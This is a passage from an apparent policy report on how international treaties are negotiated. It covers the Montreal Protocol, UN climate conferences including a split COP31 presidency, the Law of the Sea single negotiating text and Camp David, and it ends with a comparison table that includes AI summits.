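| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997 | Zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from 1994 | Zero from 1996 |

Within five years of adopting the Montreal Protocol, governments had gone from agreeing to halve CFC use to agreeing to end it, with an earlier deadline. They have adjusted the protocol seven times, most recently in 2018.

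The procedure applies only to chemicals already on the protocol's lists. Adding a new one requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties have adopted five amendments.

### Trade bans, money and engineers

The protocol also made it costly for countries to stay out. Its trade rules, set out in UNEP's *Article 4*, required parties to stop importing CFCs and halons from non-parties in 1990 and to stop exporting these chemicals to them in 1993. Parties also agreed to ban imports from non-parties of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. They considered extending the ban to products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics, but decided in 1993 that this was impractical.

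Two details made these rules more effective. A country outside the protocol could escape the bans by proving that it met the limits, so the rules penalised using the chemicals more than refusing to sign. And a party that had not accepted the limits on a particular chemical counted as a non-party for that chemical, which gave countries a reason to ratify the amendments too. South Korea, a large exporter of cars and refrigerators, is the usual example of a country that joined because of the trade rules. It joined in 1992, before the import bans on such products began. As more countries joined, those still outside had fewer trading partners.

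China and India wanted money before they would join the Montreal Protocol. In London in 1990, the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra costs that developing countries face in complying, such as converting a factory to another refrigerant. This gives the fund a clear rule for what it covers. The parties budgeted $160 million for the first three years and promised $80 million more if China and India joined, which both did by 1992. An executive committee of seven developing and seven developed countries runs the fund. Its budget for 2024 to 2026 was $965 million, which is modest by the standards of climate finance.

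The expert panels deal with practical questions as well as atmospheric chemistry. The panel on technology and economics includes many engineers from the industries that use the chemicals. They have a stake in the answers, but they also know which substitutes work. When the panel reported that an industry could switch sooner than expected, governments had a good argument for an earlier deadline. A 1997 OECD review counted this formal link between expertise and rules among the protocol's main innovations, along with its finance, its procedure for tightening controls and its way of handling countries that fail to comply.

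### What happened to the chemicals

Every UN member state has ratified the Montreal Protocol. Countries have ended more than 99% of the production and consumption of controlled ozone-depleting substances, according to a 2025 UN statement carried by AGCanada. Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025) reports that American government scientists expect the ozone layer to recover fully later this century.

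Despite the 99% figure, companies still made almost 596,000 tonnes of supposedly phased-out substances in 2024, according to official UNEP data. The protocol does not count chemicals as production if they are entirely used up in making other chemicals. Most of this output probably falls under that exclusion, but some of it leaks. Some producers have also broken the rules. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again within about a year.

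In 2009 a few governments proposed adding hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the greenhouse gases that many companies had adopted in place of CFCs, to the protocol. India and several Gulf states resisted, partly because their people needed air conditioning and the alternatives to HFCs were expensive. The parties adopted the Kigali Amendment seven years later, in October 2016. It requires countries to cut their use of HFCs by at least 80% by the late 2040s. Most developing countries had to freeze their use in 2024, while India, the Gulf states and a few others have until 2028. Bans on trading HFCs with countries outside the amendment do not begin until 2033.

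IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), a fact sheet from a group that campaigns for HFC cuts, projects that the Kigali Amendment will avoid up to 0.5°C of warming, but this depends on countries meeting limits that are decades away. Still, the amendment is a rare case of governments using one treaty to fix a problem it had created for another, without merging the two.

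The ozone system is also under strain. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) says the workload is growing because countries are phasing out the last older chemicals while they begin to reduce HFCs. At the meeting it covers, UNEP officials presented options for running the system more cheaply and described what would happen if only 75% of contributions arrived.

### The voting rule that climate negotiators never adopted

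Governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) in 1992. They strengthened it with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding targets for rich countries, and then with the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which every country sets its own targets. The members of the convention meet every year at a conference of the parties, or COP.

The presidency of the climate conference rotates among the five UN regional groups: Africa, Asia and the Pacific, Eastern Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Western Europe and others, which includes Australia and Türkiye. The countries in a group must agree on a candidate, so any of them can hold up the choice. Russia opposed EU members as hosts of the 2024 conference, and Azerbaijan emerged as the compromise only eleven months before the conference opened. If a group can't agree, the conference is held in Bonn. The president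 can come from a country other than the one where delegates meet. Fiji presided in Bonn in 2017, and Chile in Madrid in 2019.

The climate conferences were supposed to have a voting rule much like the one for ozone. Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, explains that the secretariat based its draft rules of procedure on earlier treaties, including the ozone ones. Draft rule 42 allowed a two-thirds vote as a last resort. But before the first conference, in Berlin in 1995, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters insisted on consensus for all substantive decisions. American lobbyists with links to the fossil fuel industry advised them, passing notes to delegates during the sessions until the chair banned anyone without a government badge from the floor.

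Besides the oil exporters, the United States, France and other donors also resisted majority voting on money, since developing countries could outvote them. Governments had to adopt the rules of procedure by consensus, so opponents of voting could block the voting rule. More than thirty years later, the parties still apply the draft rules at every conference, except for rule 42, which covers voting.

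The parties can still decide a few matters by vote. Three quarters of them can amend the convention, and in 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed an amendment to add a voting rule. Too few countries supported it, and each government would have had to ratify the change.

No document defines consensus precisely, and presidents have sometimes decided that an objection did not count. Patricia Espinosa, the Mexican foreign minister, overruled Bolivia in Cancún in 2010, saying that consensus did not mean unanimity. In Doha two years later, the conference's Qatari president ignored Russia's request to speak. Depledge concludes that the missing rule has left more uncertainty than a vote would. It has also given presidents a great deal of discretion.

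### How brackets disappear

Climate negotiators put square brackets around any words that at least one country has not accepted. Where countries want different things, the draft lists the alternatives as numbered options. Small groups work through each part of the text, usually under two facilitators, one from a developed and one from a developing country. They collect proposals, merge those that overlap and look for wording that can replace several options. Ministers take over the hardest questions in the second week. Finally, the presidency issues a clean draft with its best guess at what everyone will accept.

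The brackets that mark disputed text in a draft can disappear because countries have agreed or because the presidency has dropped the subject. Brazil's presidency of COP30, held in Belém in November 2025, illustrates both. Countries and groups had proposed eight extra agenda items, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025). Arguing over such proposals can take days before any real work begins. Brazil moved disputed subjects such as trade measures into its own consultations. According to ECIU's *COP30*, these became talks on an overall political text, the "mutirão" decision, named after an Indigenous word for collective work.

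A draft text at COP30 included three options for a roadmap on moving away from fossil fuels, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *COP30 decisions*. *This year’s climate talks saw real progress* counts more than 80 countries that supported a roadmap, but Saudi Arabia, Russia and others refused, and the final text did not include one. Brazil then promised to draw up a roadmap itself as conference president, which did not require other countries' agreement or commit them to anything.

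Jonas Tallberg explained in a 2010 article that a chair gains influence from private information and control over procedure. Governments tell the chair what they could accept, which they would not tell each other, and the chair controls the order of business and often the draft. This helps the parties find agreements they would otherwise miss, but it also lets the chair choose, among several acceptable agreements, the one that suits its own government. Tallberg found both effects in the European Union, in trade talks and in UN environmental conferences. The chair gains further influence when all proposals are made as changes to a single negotiating text that the chair holds.

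### Copenhagen and Paris

Denmark, which held the presidency of the 2009 climate conference in Copenhagen, had prepared a compromise text and shown it to a small number of governments. *The Guardian* published a version on the second day of the conference, and many developing countries concluded that the official talks were a sham. The official drafts were far too long and contained too much disputed wording for leaders to settle, but the Danes could no longer propose their own text without confirming that suspicion. Lars Løkke Rasmussen, the Danish prime minister, took over as president of the conference for the final days with little experience of UN procedure.

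Fewer than thirty leaders then negotiated a new text, the Copenhagen Accord. Barack Obama settled the last points with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa, and announced a deal before most delegations had seen the text. In the closing session, six countries openly opposed the accord, so the conference could only "take note" of it rather than adopt it.

France, which presided over the 2015 Paris conference, also drafted compromises, but only after the countries' negotiators had handed over their bracketed text at the end of the first week. Laurent Fabius, the foreign minister, then gave each new version to everyone at the same time and had pairs of ministers consult on the disputed points. The draft still contained hundreds of brackets on the Wednesday of the second week, about 50 a day later, and none in the final version. The 150 world leaders came at the start to give political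 support and then left, so negotiators didn't have to draft while the leaders waited.

At the end, French officials used their procedural power boldly. The final draft said that developed countries "shall" set economy-wide targets, and the American government feared that this wording would require the Senate's approval. The secretariat read out a change to "should" among a list of technical corrections, and Fabius brought down the gavel without calling on Nicaragua, which had asked to speak. Danish officials could hardly have done either in 2009. The French could partly because delegates trusted them, and few in Paris felt that the French had hidden anything from them.

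In a 2015 book, the negotiation researcher Kai Monheim compared the Copenhagen climate conference with the one in Cancún a year later, where nearly the same governments adopted most of the Copenhagen Accord's content. He also compared failed and successful talks on trade and on genetically modified organisms, and interviewed 62 organisers and negotiators. In the successful cases, the organisers ran a more open and inclusive process, and delegates had more confidence in the chair.

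Comparing talks only a year or two apart keeps countries' interests roughly constant, but a failure at one conference also changes the next. Governments went to Cancún with lower expectations and a strong wish to avoid another embarrassment, which would have helped any host. People who know how a conference ended may also remember its chair too kindly or too harshly. Paris had more obvious advantages. The United States and China had announced their targets together in November 2014, and most countries had submitted national pledges before the conference began, so nobody had to bargain over each country's share of the cuts. Good management probably decided whether Paris produced a formal agreement and how strong some of its wording was, but it could not have produced the American and Chinese pledges.

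### Two presidents in Antalya

Australia and Türkiye both wanted to host the 2026 conference, COP31, and neither would give way until the last days of the meeting in Belém. They settled on an unusual division of roles, which the UNFCCC's *Türkiye-Australia Partnership Modalities* (2025) sets out.

| Türkiye | Australia |
|---|---|
| Formal president of the conference | "President of Negotiations", with exclusive authority over them |
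| Hosts the conference and the leaders' summit in Türkiye | Sets the agenda for a preparatory meeting in the Pacific |
| Runs the programme of voluntary initiatives | Produces the draft texts |
| Acts under the UN's draft rules of procedure | Chooses the facilitators and leads consultations |

If the two governments disagreed, they would consult until both were satisfied. The agreement included no way to break a deadlock. It also left the conference's Turkish president to chair the meetings, although an Australian would decide what to present to the delegates.

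The arrangement seemed to work at first. After a preparatory session in Bonn in June, the COP31 Presidency (2026) called the partnership a success. Midway through the conference, Chris Bowen, the Australian energy minister who led the negotiations, said that 160 items were under discussion. He reported good progress on several issues but expected some to need more technical work, according to Anadolu's *COP31 Müzakereler Başkanı Bowen* (2026).

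The cover decision, an overall political text that no treaty requires, caused the trouble. Power Shift Africa's *History* traces its drafts. The first, on 16 November, ran to 18 pages and called for faster action to phase out fossil fuels. The second, three days later, did not mention fossil fuels, after pressure from Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters. The presidency promised another version by Saturday morning but released it only at dawn on Sunday, two days after the conference was due to end.

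In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) rely on unnamed sources to describe what happened between drafts. Several groups of developing countries said that nobody had consulted them since Thursday. On Saturday evening, the EU and its allies told the presidency that they would reject a text without the fossil fuel roadmap. Delegates from other groups went first to the Australians and then to the Turks to argue the opposite. One frustrated negotiator suggested that Türkiye take over the talks. Chatterjee and Kung write for a network critical of the EU, but nobody disputes the long wait for a text.

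*Who gets to explain a failure?* (COP Observatory, 2026) is an account by Jen Iris Allan, a political scientist who was in the room for the discussion of what had become the Antalya Pact. Murat Kurum, the Turkish minister who was the formal president, opened the discussion on Sunday afternoon. He let the EU speak, then cut off Ghana's minister about a minute into a statement for the African Group because he wanted to finish his introduction. He seemed not to know how to handle the point of order that followed. When the head of the UN climate secretariat came over to advise him, a live microphone picked up Kurum telling him to sit down.

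The EU, Norway, Panama, Vanuatu, Belize and the Marshall Islands were among those that rejected the pact. The conference was the first since Copenhagen to end without an overall agreement, according to *COP flop triggers backlash in Australia; Pacific nations express despair* (Menon and Jackson, 2026). The parties still adopted many separate decisions, but Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) describes those on support for workers and on climate disasters as fairly limited or procedural. About 80 countries also signed a pledge to get 35% of their final energy use from electricity by 2035, much like the joint pledges known as "gift baskets" at the Nuclear Security Summits.

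Even a better chair could not easily have reconciled the EU, which demanded a reference to fossil fuels, with the Arab Group, which refused one. Brazil had faced the same dispute a year earlier with a single president and had also taken the roadmap out. The main difference was that in Belém the EU accepted the result. Having two presidents did allow delegations to lobby each of them separately, and a single president who had run the consultations would probably have handled the closing session better. Many African governments objected more to the lack of money, since the pact promised to triple funding for adaptation by 2035 without naming a sum.

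Some people think the failure matters little. Lowy Institute's *COP31* argues that cover decisions reflect the lowest common denominator and mostly send a signal, so an honest failure can be more useful than wording that disguises disagreement. One delegate in Antalya had asked the presidency to issue a declaration in its own name and limit the formal decisions to matters on which countries agreed. The declaration would in effect have been a chair's summary, and the parties could have finished their other work on time.

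### Whether a vote would have helped

Panama warned before the final session that it would reject any outcome that did not make majority votes possible. *The COP We Need #6* (Goodfellow, 2026) quotes its letter, which asked for decisions by simple majority whenever consensus proved impossible. The parties instead postponed the agenda item on decision-making to the next conference.

Voting might not have given Panama the text it wanted. Supporters of the fossil fuel roadmap said about 130 countries backed them, but Allan found that far fewer objected to the pact at the decisive moment. Chatterjee and Kung count more than 100 developing countries in groups that did not support the roadmap. The known objectors, including all 27 EU members, number perhaps 40 of the 198 parties. Many others disliked the pact but were willing to accept it. Under a two-thirds rule, the parties could therefore have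 adopted the text that Panama and the EU rejected.

The ozone rule would probably have led to another result, because it requires majorities of both developed and developing countries. European countries make up most of the developed group in the climate convention, so they could have stopped the pact, while developing countries could have stopped a roadmap. A double majority prevents one or two governments from blocking a decision, but it can't produce one when the two groups disagree.

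### Easier chemicals

Ozone was also a much easier problem than climate change. A small number of companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont alone made about a quarter. CFCs mattered to a few industries, whereas fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy. In a 2007 article, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cited estimates from the 1980s that the United States would gain far more from cutting CFCs than it would spend, even if no other country acted. He also cited estimates that the Kyoto Protocol would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it only $12 billion in benefits. Economists have since raised their estimates of climate damage a great deal, but governments relied on the older ones when they negotiated.

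The low cost of substitution was partly a result of the treaty itself. Substitutes were not yet ready in 1986, when DuPont said that it could have them in about five years if regulation created a market. The protocol created that market, and the expert panels then told governments which replacements worked.

The phase-out of methyl bromide is a rough test of how much design matters, because the ozone system applied the same adjustment procedure, trade rules and panels that had worked well for CFCs. Farmers used this ozone-depleting chemical to kill pests in soil, and for some crops they had no equally good substitute. Developed countries were due to stop using it in 2005, but the United States kept obtaining exemptions for more than ten years, largely for strawberry growers. Methyl bromide was harder to replace than CFCs, and it took much longer to phase out under the same design.

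Both the climate and ozone treaties have covered hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), so the two forums can be compared on the same gases. The Kyoto Protocol included HFCs from 1997, but rich countries could meet their targets by cutting any of the covered gases, and developing countries had no targets. Governments agreed on a schedule for nearly every country's use of HFCs only after they moved the subject to the ozone treaty, where the negotiations took seven years. That treaty already had a fund, panels of engineers, and officials who dealt with the same companies. Its design was not the only reason for the agreement, since governments chose HFCs partly because they were easier to replace than coal or oil.

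## The single negotiating text in the Law of the Sea conference

At the Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, which ran from 1973 to 1982, the chairs of the main committees wrote drafts covering most of the treaty in 1975, and governments spent the next seven years changing them. Governments at a climate conference have far less time to argue about the text, because the presidency usually issues its clean draft in the second week. The Law of the Sea convention sets the rules for shipping, fishing, offshore oil and seabed mining, and has about 170 parties, not including the United States.

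### About 150 states and no draft

Governments had tried twice before to agree on the law of the sea. The 1958 conference worked from a draft by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, and produced four separate treaties, so each state could join only the ones it liked. The conference did not settle how far a country's territorial sea extends from its coast. A second conference, in 1960, fell one vote short of settling this.

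In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, asked the General Assembly to reserve the deep seabed for the benefit of mankind. Companies hoped to mine its manganese nodules, which are metal-rich lumps that lie on the seabed. The Assembly called a third conference on the law of the sea to deal with the whole ocean at once, because the problems were closely connected.

Tommy Koh, the Singaporean diplomat who was the conference's last president, lists its difficulties in *The Negotiating Process of UNCLOS III*. The agenda had 25 items, as many as 164 states took part, and a preparatory committee of 91 members had produced competing proposals instead of a draft treaty. Koh also names thirteen interest groups, including landlocked states, states bordering straits, and countries whose land mines produced metals also found on the seabed. Most of these groups cut across the usual divisions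 between rich and poor or East and West. According to McWhinney's *The Codifying Conference as an Instrument of International Law-Making*, about 5,000 delegates and observers from 148 states met in Caracas for ten weeks in 1974 without agreeing on anything.

Delegates had adopted two principles to hold the talks together. The first was the package deal, under which they would settle everything in one treaty that each state had to accept or reject as a whole. The second was a "gentleman's agreement" not to vote on matters of substance until two thirds of those voting, including a majority of the states at that session, agreed that every effort at consensus had been exhausted. The reasoning, according to United Nations (2014), was that a majority could outvote the rest, but the resulting rules would not last if important states ignored them.

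### From rival drafts to one text

In April 1975 the conference asked the chairs of its three main committees to write one text each. Lake's *Report on the Third Session of the U.N. Conference* called this an expedient after six weeks of deadlock that at least gave delegates something to take home. The chairs could choose among existing proposals or write their own wording. They handed out the texts on the last day of the session, so nobody could debate them.

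| Date | Document | Who settled the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | "Main trends" paper in one committee | The committee's officers, who kept the main alternatives |
| May 1975 | Informal single negotiating text | Each chair, on his own judgement |
| 1976 | Revised single negotiating text | The chairs again, after further discussion |
| July 1977 | Informal composite negotiating text | The president and chairs together, with each chair deciding on his own subjects |
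| 1979–1980 | Three revisions of the composite text | The same team, but only where a change had wide support |
| 1981 | Official draft convention | The same team; governments could then propose formal amendments |

The quality of the 1975 texts depended on the talks behind them. Stevenson and Oxman (1975), in *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea*, describe how the chair of the Second Committee, which dealt with coastal zones and navigation, could draw on drafts from several informal groups. The best known of these groups brought together legal experts from about 40 countries under Jens Evensen, a Norwegian minister. In the First Committee, which dealt with seabed mining, the head of the working group first drafted a text that mostly reflected the views of developing countries, then began private consultations that seemed to be leading to a compromise. The deadline passed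 before he finished, so the one-sided version went into the text. Stevenson and Oxman were American negotiators and had their own view of what was one-sided, but they praised much of the Second Committee's text.

Seabed mining caused another dispute in 1977. Evensen had led talks on it that year, but Paul Engo of Cameroon, the First Committee's chair, changed the outcome before putting it into the composite text. Elliot Richardson, the chief American negotiator, called the result fundamentally unacceptable and objected to the way Engo had produced it. The conference president, Hamilton Shirley Amerasinghe of Sri Lanka, had already written in the United Nations' *Memorandum by the President of the Conference on document A/CONF.62/WP.10* (1977) that each chair alone was responsible for his own part of the text.

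The following spring, governments limited the chairs' freedom. Changes now had to come from the negotiations. Nobody could introduce one on his own initiative unless he had presented it to the full conference and found "widespread and substantial support", enough to improve the chances of consensus. An earlier version of the rule set the threshold at an "overwhelming majority" (United Nations, 1978). Neither phrase specified a number, so the president and chairs still had to judge how much support was enough. The conference also set up seven negotiating groups for the hardest subjects.

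### Why a text without endorsement could work

None of these texts was binding. In a note introducing the United Nations' *Informal Single Negotiating Text* (1975), Amerasinghe wrote that the text was a procedural device and that any government could still propose something else. Buzan (1981), in *Negotiating by Consensus*, thought that such a text still had the vital function of moving states from their different starting positions towards a common one.

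There are several likely reasons. A government that proposes a compromise reveals how far it will go, and its opponents can then ask for more. A chair can propose the same compromise without weakening any government's position, and a government can discuss it without having accepted it. With a single draft, those who want a change must also persuade others to alter the existing wording. Because the draft covers every subject, an official can show a reluctant ministry what the country would gain on fishing in return for giving way on navigation.

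The text therefore had more influence than its status suggested. Amerasinghe stressed that it was unlike the expert draft of 1958, which stood unless the required majority rejected it. The United Nations account acknowledges that, in practice, delegations found it hard to change what the chairs had written, and that the chairs' power was "enormous". Some chairs used this power cautiously. In *Report by Mr. Andres Aguilar M., Chairman of the Second Committee*, Aguilar (1976) explained that he had stopped offering compromises to the negotiating groups because delegates might think he was replacing the text they were discussing.

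Buzan added that a single text has to reflect the main trends of opinion to be useful. The early seabed drafts didn't, so they gave each side something to attack. The method works best when a chair already has a fair idea of where agreement lies.

### The one-text procedure at Camp David

Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, developed a similar method for mediators, called the one-text procedure. The mediator asks each side about its interests and writes a rough draft. Neither side has to accept it, but each explains what is wrong with it, and the mediator revises it and asks again. *Overview of the One-Text Procedure* points out that this makes use of people's natural willingness to criticise, since their objections show what they need. When the mediator can't improve the draft any further, the two sides must accept or reject it.

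US President Jimmy Carter used the procedure in September 1978 at Camp David, his country retreat, with Egyptian President Anwar Sadat and Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin. Sadat and Begin were soon not on speaking terms, so Carter carried proposals between them. A team of American experts kept in touch with both delegations and drafted wording to bridge their differences, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Fisher and his co-author William Ury later counted about 23 drafts in thirteen days. Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty the next year.

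A conference of 150 states can copy only part of Carter's approach. Carter could learn what two leaders wanted and get an answer from them the same day, whereas a Law of the Sea committee chair heard from dozens of delegations that had to consult their capitals. Carter could also offer inducements, such as help in building air bases to replace those Israel would give up in Sinai. The committee chairs had no money to offer, and they came from countries with interests in the outcome.

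Either leader at Camp David could have ended the talks by refusing, so the draft had to satisfy both, whereas one country's refusal at the conference did not stop the others from adopting the treaty. Carter had also split the subject into two documents, one on peace between Egypt and Israel and the other on the West Bank and Gaza. JTA's *Israeli-Egyptian Peace Negotiations Focusing on U.S. Draft Treaty* reported him as saying that the two were not legally connected. The first led to a lasting treaty, but the second was never fully carried out and would have held up the first in a package deal.

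### Straits in exchange for coastal zones

The trade between naval powers and coastal states shows why a package was attractive. Many countries had traditionally claimed a territorial sea of three nautical miles, but by the 1970s a growing number claimed twelve, and a few in Latin America claimed 200. A twelve-mile limit would change the law in more than 100 straits. Under a three-mile limit, any strait more than six miles wide has a strip of high seas down the middle, where anyone can sail or fly, but a twelve-mile limit removes that strip from every strait up to 24 miles wide.

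Ships would still have a right of "innocent passage" through the territorial sea, but submarines would have to surface to use it and aircraft would have no such right. The United States and the Soviet Union both found these limits unacceptable. Coastal states, meanwhile, wanted control over fish and oil far from shore. Countries with large distant-water fishing fleets had little reason to grant this without getting something in return.

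The 1975 text combined three things:

- Coastal states could extend the territorial sea to twelve miles.
- Ships and aircraft gained a right of "transit passage" through straits used for international navigation, which the states on either side could not suspend.
- Coastal states gained rights over the fish, oil and other resources within 200 miles, in what became known as the exclusive economic zone. Everyone else kept the freedom to sail, fly and lay cables there.

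Britain and Fiji chaired the informal group that prepared the straits articles. To reassure states bordering the straits, the articles required ships to pass without delay and to follow international rules on safety and pollution. The states bordering a strait could also propose shipping lanes, and the international body concerned could not impose lanes without their consent. Aguilar reported in 1976 that the great majority of delegations found the text an acceptable basis for negotiation, although some bordering states still wanted changes.

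Coastal states gained enormously from the economic zone. Stevenson and Oxman estimated that such zones would cover about 40% of the sea, including most of its known oil and gas and its commercial fisheries. Landlocked countries got much less, mainly a right of access to the sea and a limited claim to share surplus fish in their neighbours' zones.

Small changes in drafting could upset the balance. Evensen's group had given coastal states authority over pollution and scientific research "as provided for in this Convention". The chair's text omitted those words, and leaving them out could have implied that the authority was unlimited. They returned, slightly altered, in the final treaty, which shows that the chair's wording could be changed, though with difficulty.

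The trade also became less dependent on the treaty. By the end of 1977, the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and the European Community had all declared 200-mile fishing zones. The conference had made the idea of such zones respectable, and they acted on it without waiting for the rest of the package.

### The computer model of a mine

Seabed mining was harder to settle. Developing countries wanted a new International Seabed Authority to do the mining and share the benefits, while industrial countries wanted guaranteed access for their companies. The eventual compromise allowed both. A company applying to mine would have to identify two sites of equal estimated value, and the Authority would keep one for itself or for developing countries. American negotiators had suggested a version of this in 1975, but developing countries turned it down then.

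The remaining question was what companies should pay. Royalties, a fixed charge on production, would give the Authority a steady income from early on, but a company would have to pay them even while losing money. A share of profits would be easier for the company and could bring in more from a very successful mine, but the Authority would need to check the company's accounts. Amerasinghe noted in his 1977 memorandum that each side had based its figures on assumptions the others did not yet accept.

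A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led by J. D. Nyhart, published a computer model in 1978 that estimated the costs and earnings of a hypothetical mine. Fisher and Ury's *Getting to Yes* describes how the model changed the talks. India had proposed an initial fee of $60 million per site, and the United States wanted none. The model showed that a company would have to pay the Indian fee about five years before earning anything, which would make most mines unworkable. But it showed that companies could afford some initial fee, contrary to what the mining industry had told American officials. Both governments changed their positions.

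Koh, who chaired the negotiating group on finance, narrowed the discussion in stages from about 140 delegations to about 30 experts, and then to four negotiators, from Argentina, Mauritius, Pakistan and the United States. The treaty let each company choose between a higher royalty and a lower royalty combined with a share of profits. The share would rise with the mine's rate of return, so the Authority would collect more from a profitable mine without ruining a less profitable one.

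Sebenius (1982), in *The computer as mediator*, argues that a credible, independent model lets negotiators say they have been convinced, which is easier than admitting they have conceded to an opponent. It can also help them find terms that leave both sides better off. But he warns that models are of little use in a clash of basic values. The MIT model's estimates of what a mine would earn could not settle whether the seabed's minerals ought to belong to everyone.

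Most of this evidence comes from people who were involved. Sebenius worked for the American delegation, and in *The Elements of Negotiation Management*, Nyhart and Samarasan (1987) credit a model that Nyhart built with helping to bring consensus. Still, it is notable that an American university's model persuaded developing countries. Its results were inconvenient for the American government too, which probably helped.

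### The vote of 1982

By 1980 most governments expected to adopt the text by consensus. Ronald Reagan then became US president and ordered a review. His administration objected to limits on seabed production and to rules that could force companies to sell their technology to the Authority. It also disliked a clause under which a later conference could change the mining rules for every party, including those that had not ratified the change.

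Negotiators made some concessions but could not satisfy the United States, which asked for a recorded vote. On 30 April 1982 the conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. Israel, Türkiye, the United States and Venezuela voted against. The abstentions included the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and West Germany. Venezuela objected to the rules on sea boundaries between neighbours. Its diplomat Aguilar had chaired the Second Committee, so the objection is some evidence that he had not simply written his government's wishes into the text.

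The convention allows states almost no reservations, or exceptions for themselves, when they join. The United States avoided this limit by not joining. In 1983 President Reagan declared an American 200-mile zone and said the country would follow the convention's navigation rules as customary law, the unwritten law that binds states because they generally follow it. Iran had already declared that only parties to the convention could claim new rights such as transit passage. The American position has largely prevailed in practice, so the United States has kept most of what it wanted from the bargain over straits without accepting the seabed rules.

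### Rewriting the seabed rules

The convention needed 60 ratifications to enter into force, and nearly all the early ones came from developing countries. An Authority without the industrial states would have had little money and few mines to regulate. From 1990 the UN Secretary-General held informal talks on changing the seabed rules. By then metal prices had fallen, mining seemed much further off, and the end of the Cold War had made many governments friendlier to private business.

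A single text helped here too. In August 1993 an anonymous draft began to circulate among the delegates, who called it the "boat paper" because it had a picture of a boat on its cover. Diplomats from both developed and developing countries had written it, but no government had to defend it as its own proposal. It became the basis for an agreement that the General Assembly adopted in July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions.

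The 1994 agreement removed the production limits and the duty to transfer technology. It guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if the country joined, and let groups of states with particular interests block decisions there. It also dropped the clause that allowed later changes to be imposed on member states. The agreement is officially a means of implementing the convention, but it prevails where the two conflict. Any state that has joined the convention since then has had to accept both.

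It also discarded the payment rates that the MIT model had helped to settle and replaced them with general principles. The International Seabed Authority's *DSM* (2017) summarises these principles as requiring that the system be fair and that rates be within the range of those for mining on land. Governments were still negotiating the rules for commercial mining in 2026, more than forty years after Koh's group agreed on detailed terms.

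Most industrial countries, including Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, joined only after the General Assembly adopted the new agreement. The convention had 166 parties by November 2014, counting the European Union, and only a few more have joined since. The four countries that voted against it in 1982 still have not joined. Several presidents have asked the US Senate to approve the treaty, but the Senate has never voted on it. Opponents argue that a group of states cannot take away another state's rights by signing a treaty among themselves, as in the Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Can Mine the Deep Seabed Without Joining the U.N. Convention*. In April 2025 Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up American licences for mining in international waters, outside the Authority's system.

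### Was the package worth nine years?

The talks were long partly because of the package, since nobody wanted to make a final concession on one subject before seeing the terms on all the others. Buzan cites the political scientist Edward Miles, who argued in 1975 that governments should never attempt anything similar again. Buzan also describes the strain on foreign ministries, which move diplomats to new posts every few years and so kept losing people who knew the subject and one another.

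Splitting off seabed mining might have saved years, since states had mostly settled the bargain over straits and coastal zones by 1977. But when the 1958 rules were divided into four treaties, states picked which ones to join. Developing countries would also have lost their best way to press the naval powers on the seabed. In the end that pressure wasn't enough, because a package deal holds a powerful state only if it can't get the benefits without joining, and the United States could have most of the navigation rules anyway.

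The chairs' power seems easier to defend. Someone had to reduce hundreds of proposals to one draft, and after 1977 governments found a reasonable way to limit that person's discretion. Continuity also mattered. The conference met in Caracas, Geneva and New York, but Amerasinghe remained its president from 1973 until his death in December 1980. When Sri Lanka dropped him from its delegation, the other governments spent the opening days of the 1978 session arguing about whether he could stay, then voted to keep him. A text carried between AI forums would instead pass through several hosts.

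### The high seas biodiversity treaty

Governments again worked from a chair's draft when they negotiated a treaty on marine life in the high seas, the waters beyond any country's economic zone. *New Law for the High Seas* (2022) dates the start of serious work to September 2018, when a UN conference opened with a mandate to write a binding agreement under the Law of the Sea convention. The subject was much narrower than in 1973. It covered protected areas, environmental assessments, help for developing countries, and the sharing of benefits from marine genes, which companies can use in medicines and other products.

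Rena Lee, a Singaporean diplomat, presided throughout. She first issued a paper setting out the options, then a full draft in 2019, which she revised several times. Her drafts kept many brackets and alternatives, so they were less bold than the texts of 1975. When delegates agreed in March 2023, after a final session that ran through the night, Lee announced that she would not reopen the substance. They adopted the treaty in June without a vote, although Russia dissociated itself from the consensus.

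The negotiations took less than five years, including a long interruption for the pandemic. The drafting was quick partly because a UN working group had been discussing the subject since 2006. Lee also avoided one source of conflict, since the treaty leaves fishing and seabed mining largely to the bodies that already regulate them.

The treaty entered into force on 17 January 2026, 120 days after the sixtieth ratification. The United States has signed but not ratified it. The treaty's voting rule resembles the gentleman's agreement of 1973. Parties must first try to agree on a new protected area by consensus. If two thirds decide that they have exhausted every effort to reach consensus, three quarters can create the area by vote. A party that objects in time, on one of a few permitted grounds, does not have to comply.

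## What the cases show about hosts, secretariats, membership and texts

One president led the negotiations for the high seas treaty, while the AI summits change chair and theme at each meeting. The table compares ten forums on design choices like these and gives the best available measure of what each has achieved.

| Forum | Host | Secretariat | Members | How it adopts texts | Main text | Follow-up | Measured result |
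|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Volunteers; no open procedure | None | By invitation | Each government decides whether to endorse | Voluntary declaration | No official check | 90 countries endorsed the 2026 text; risk thresholds dropped |
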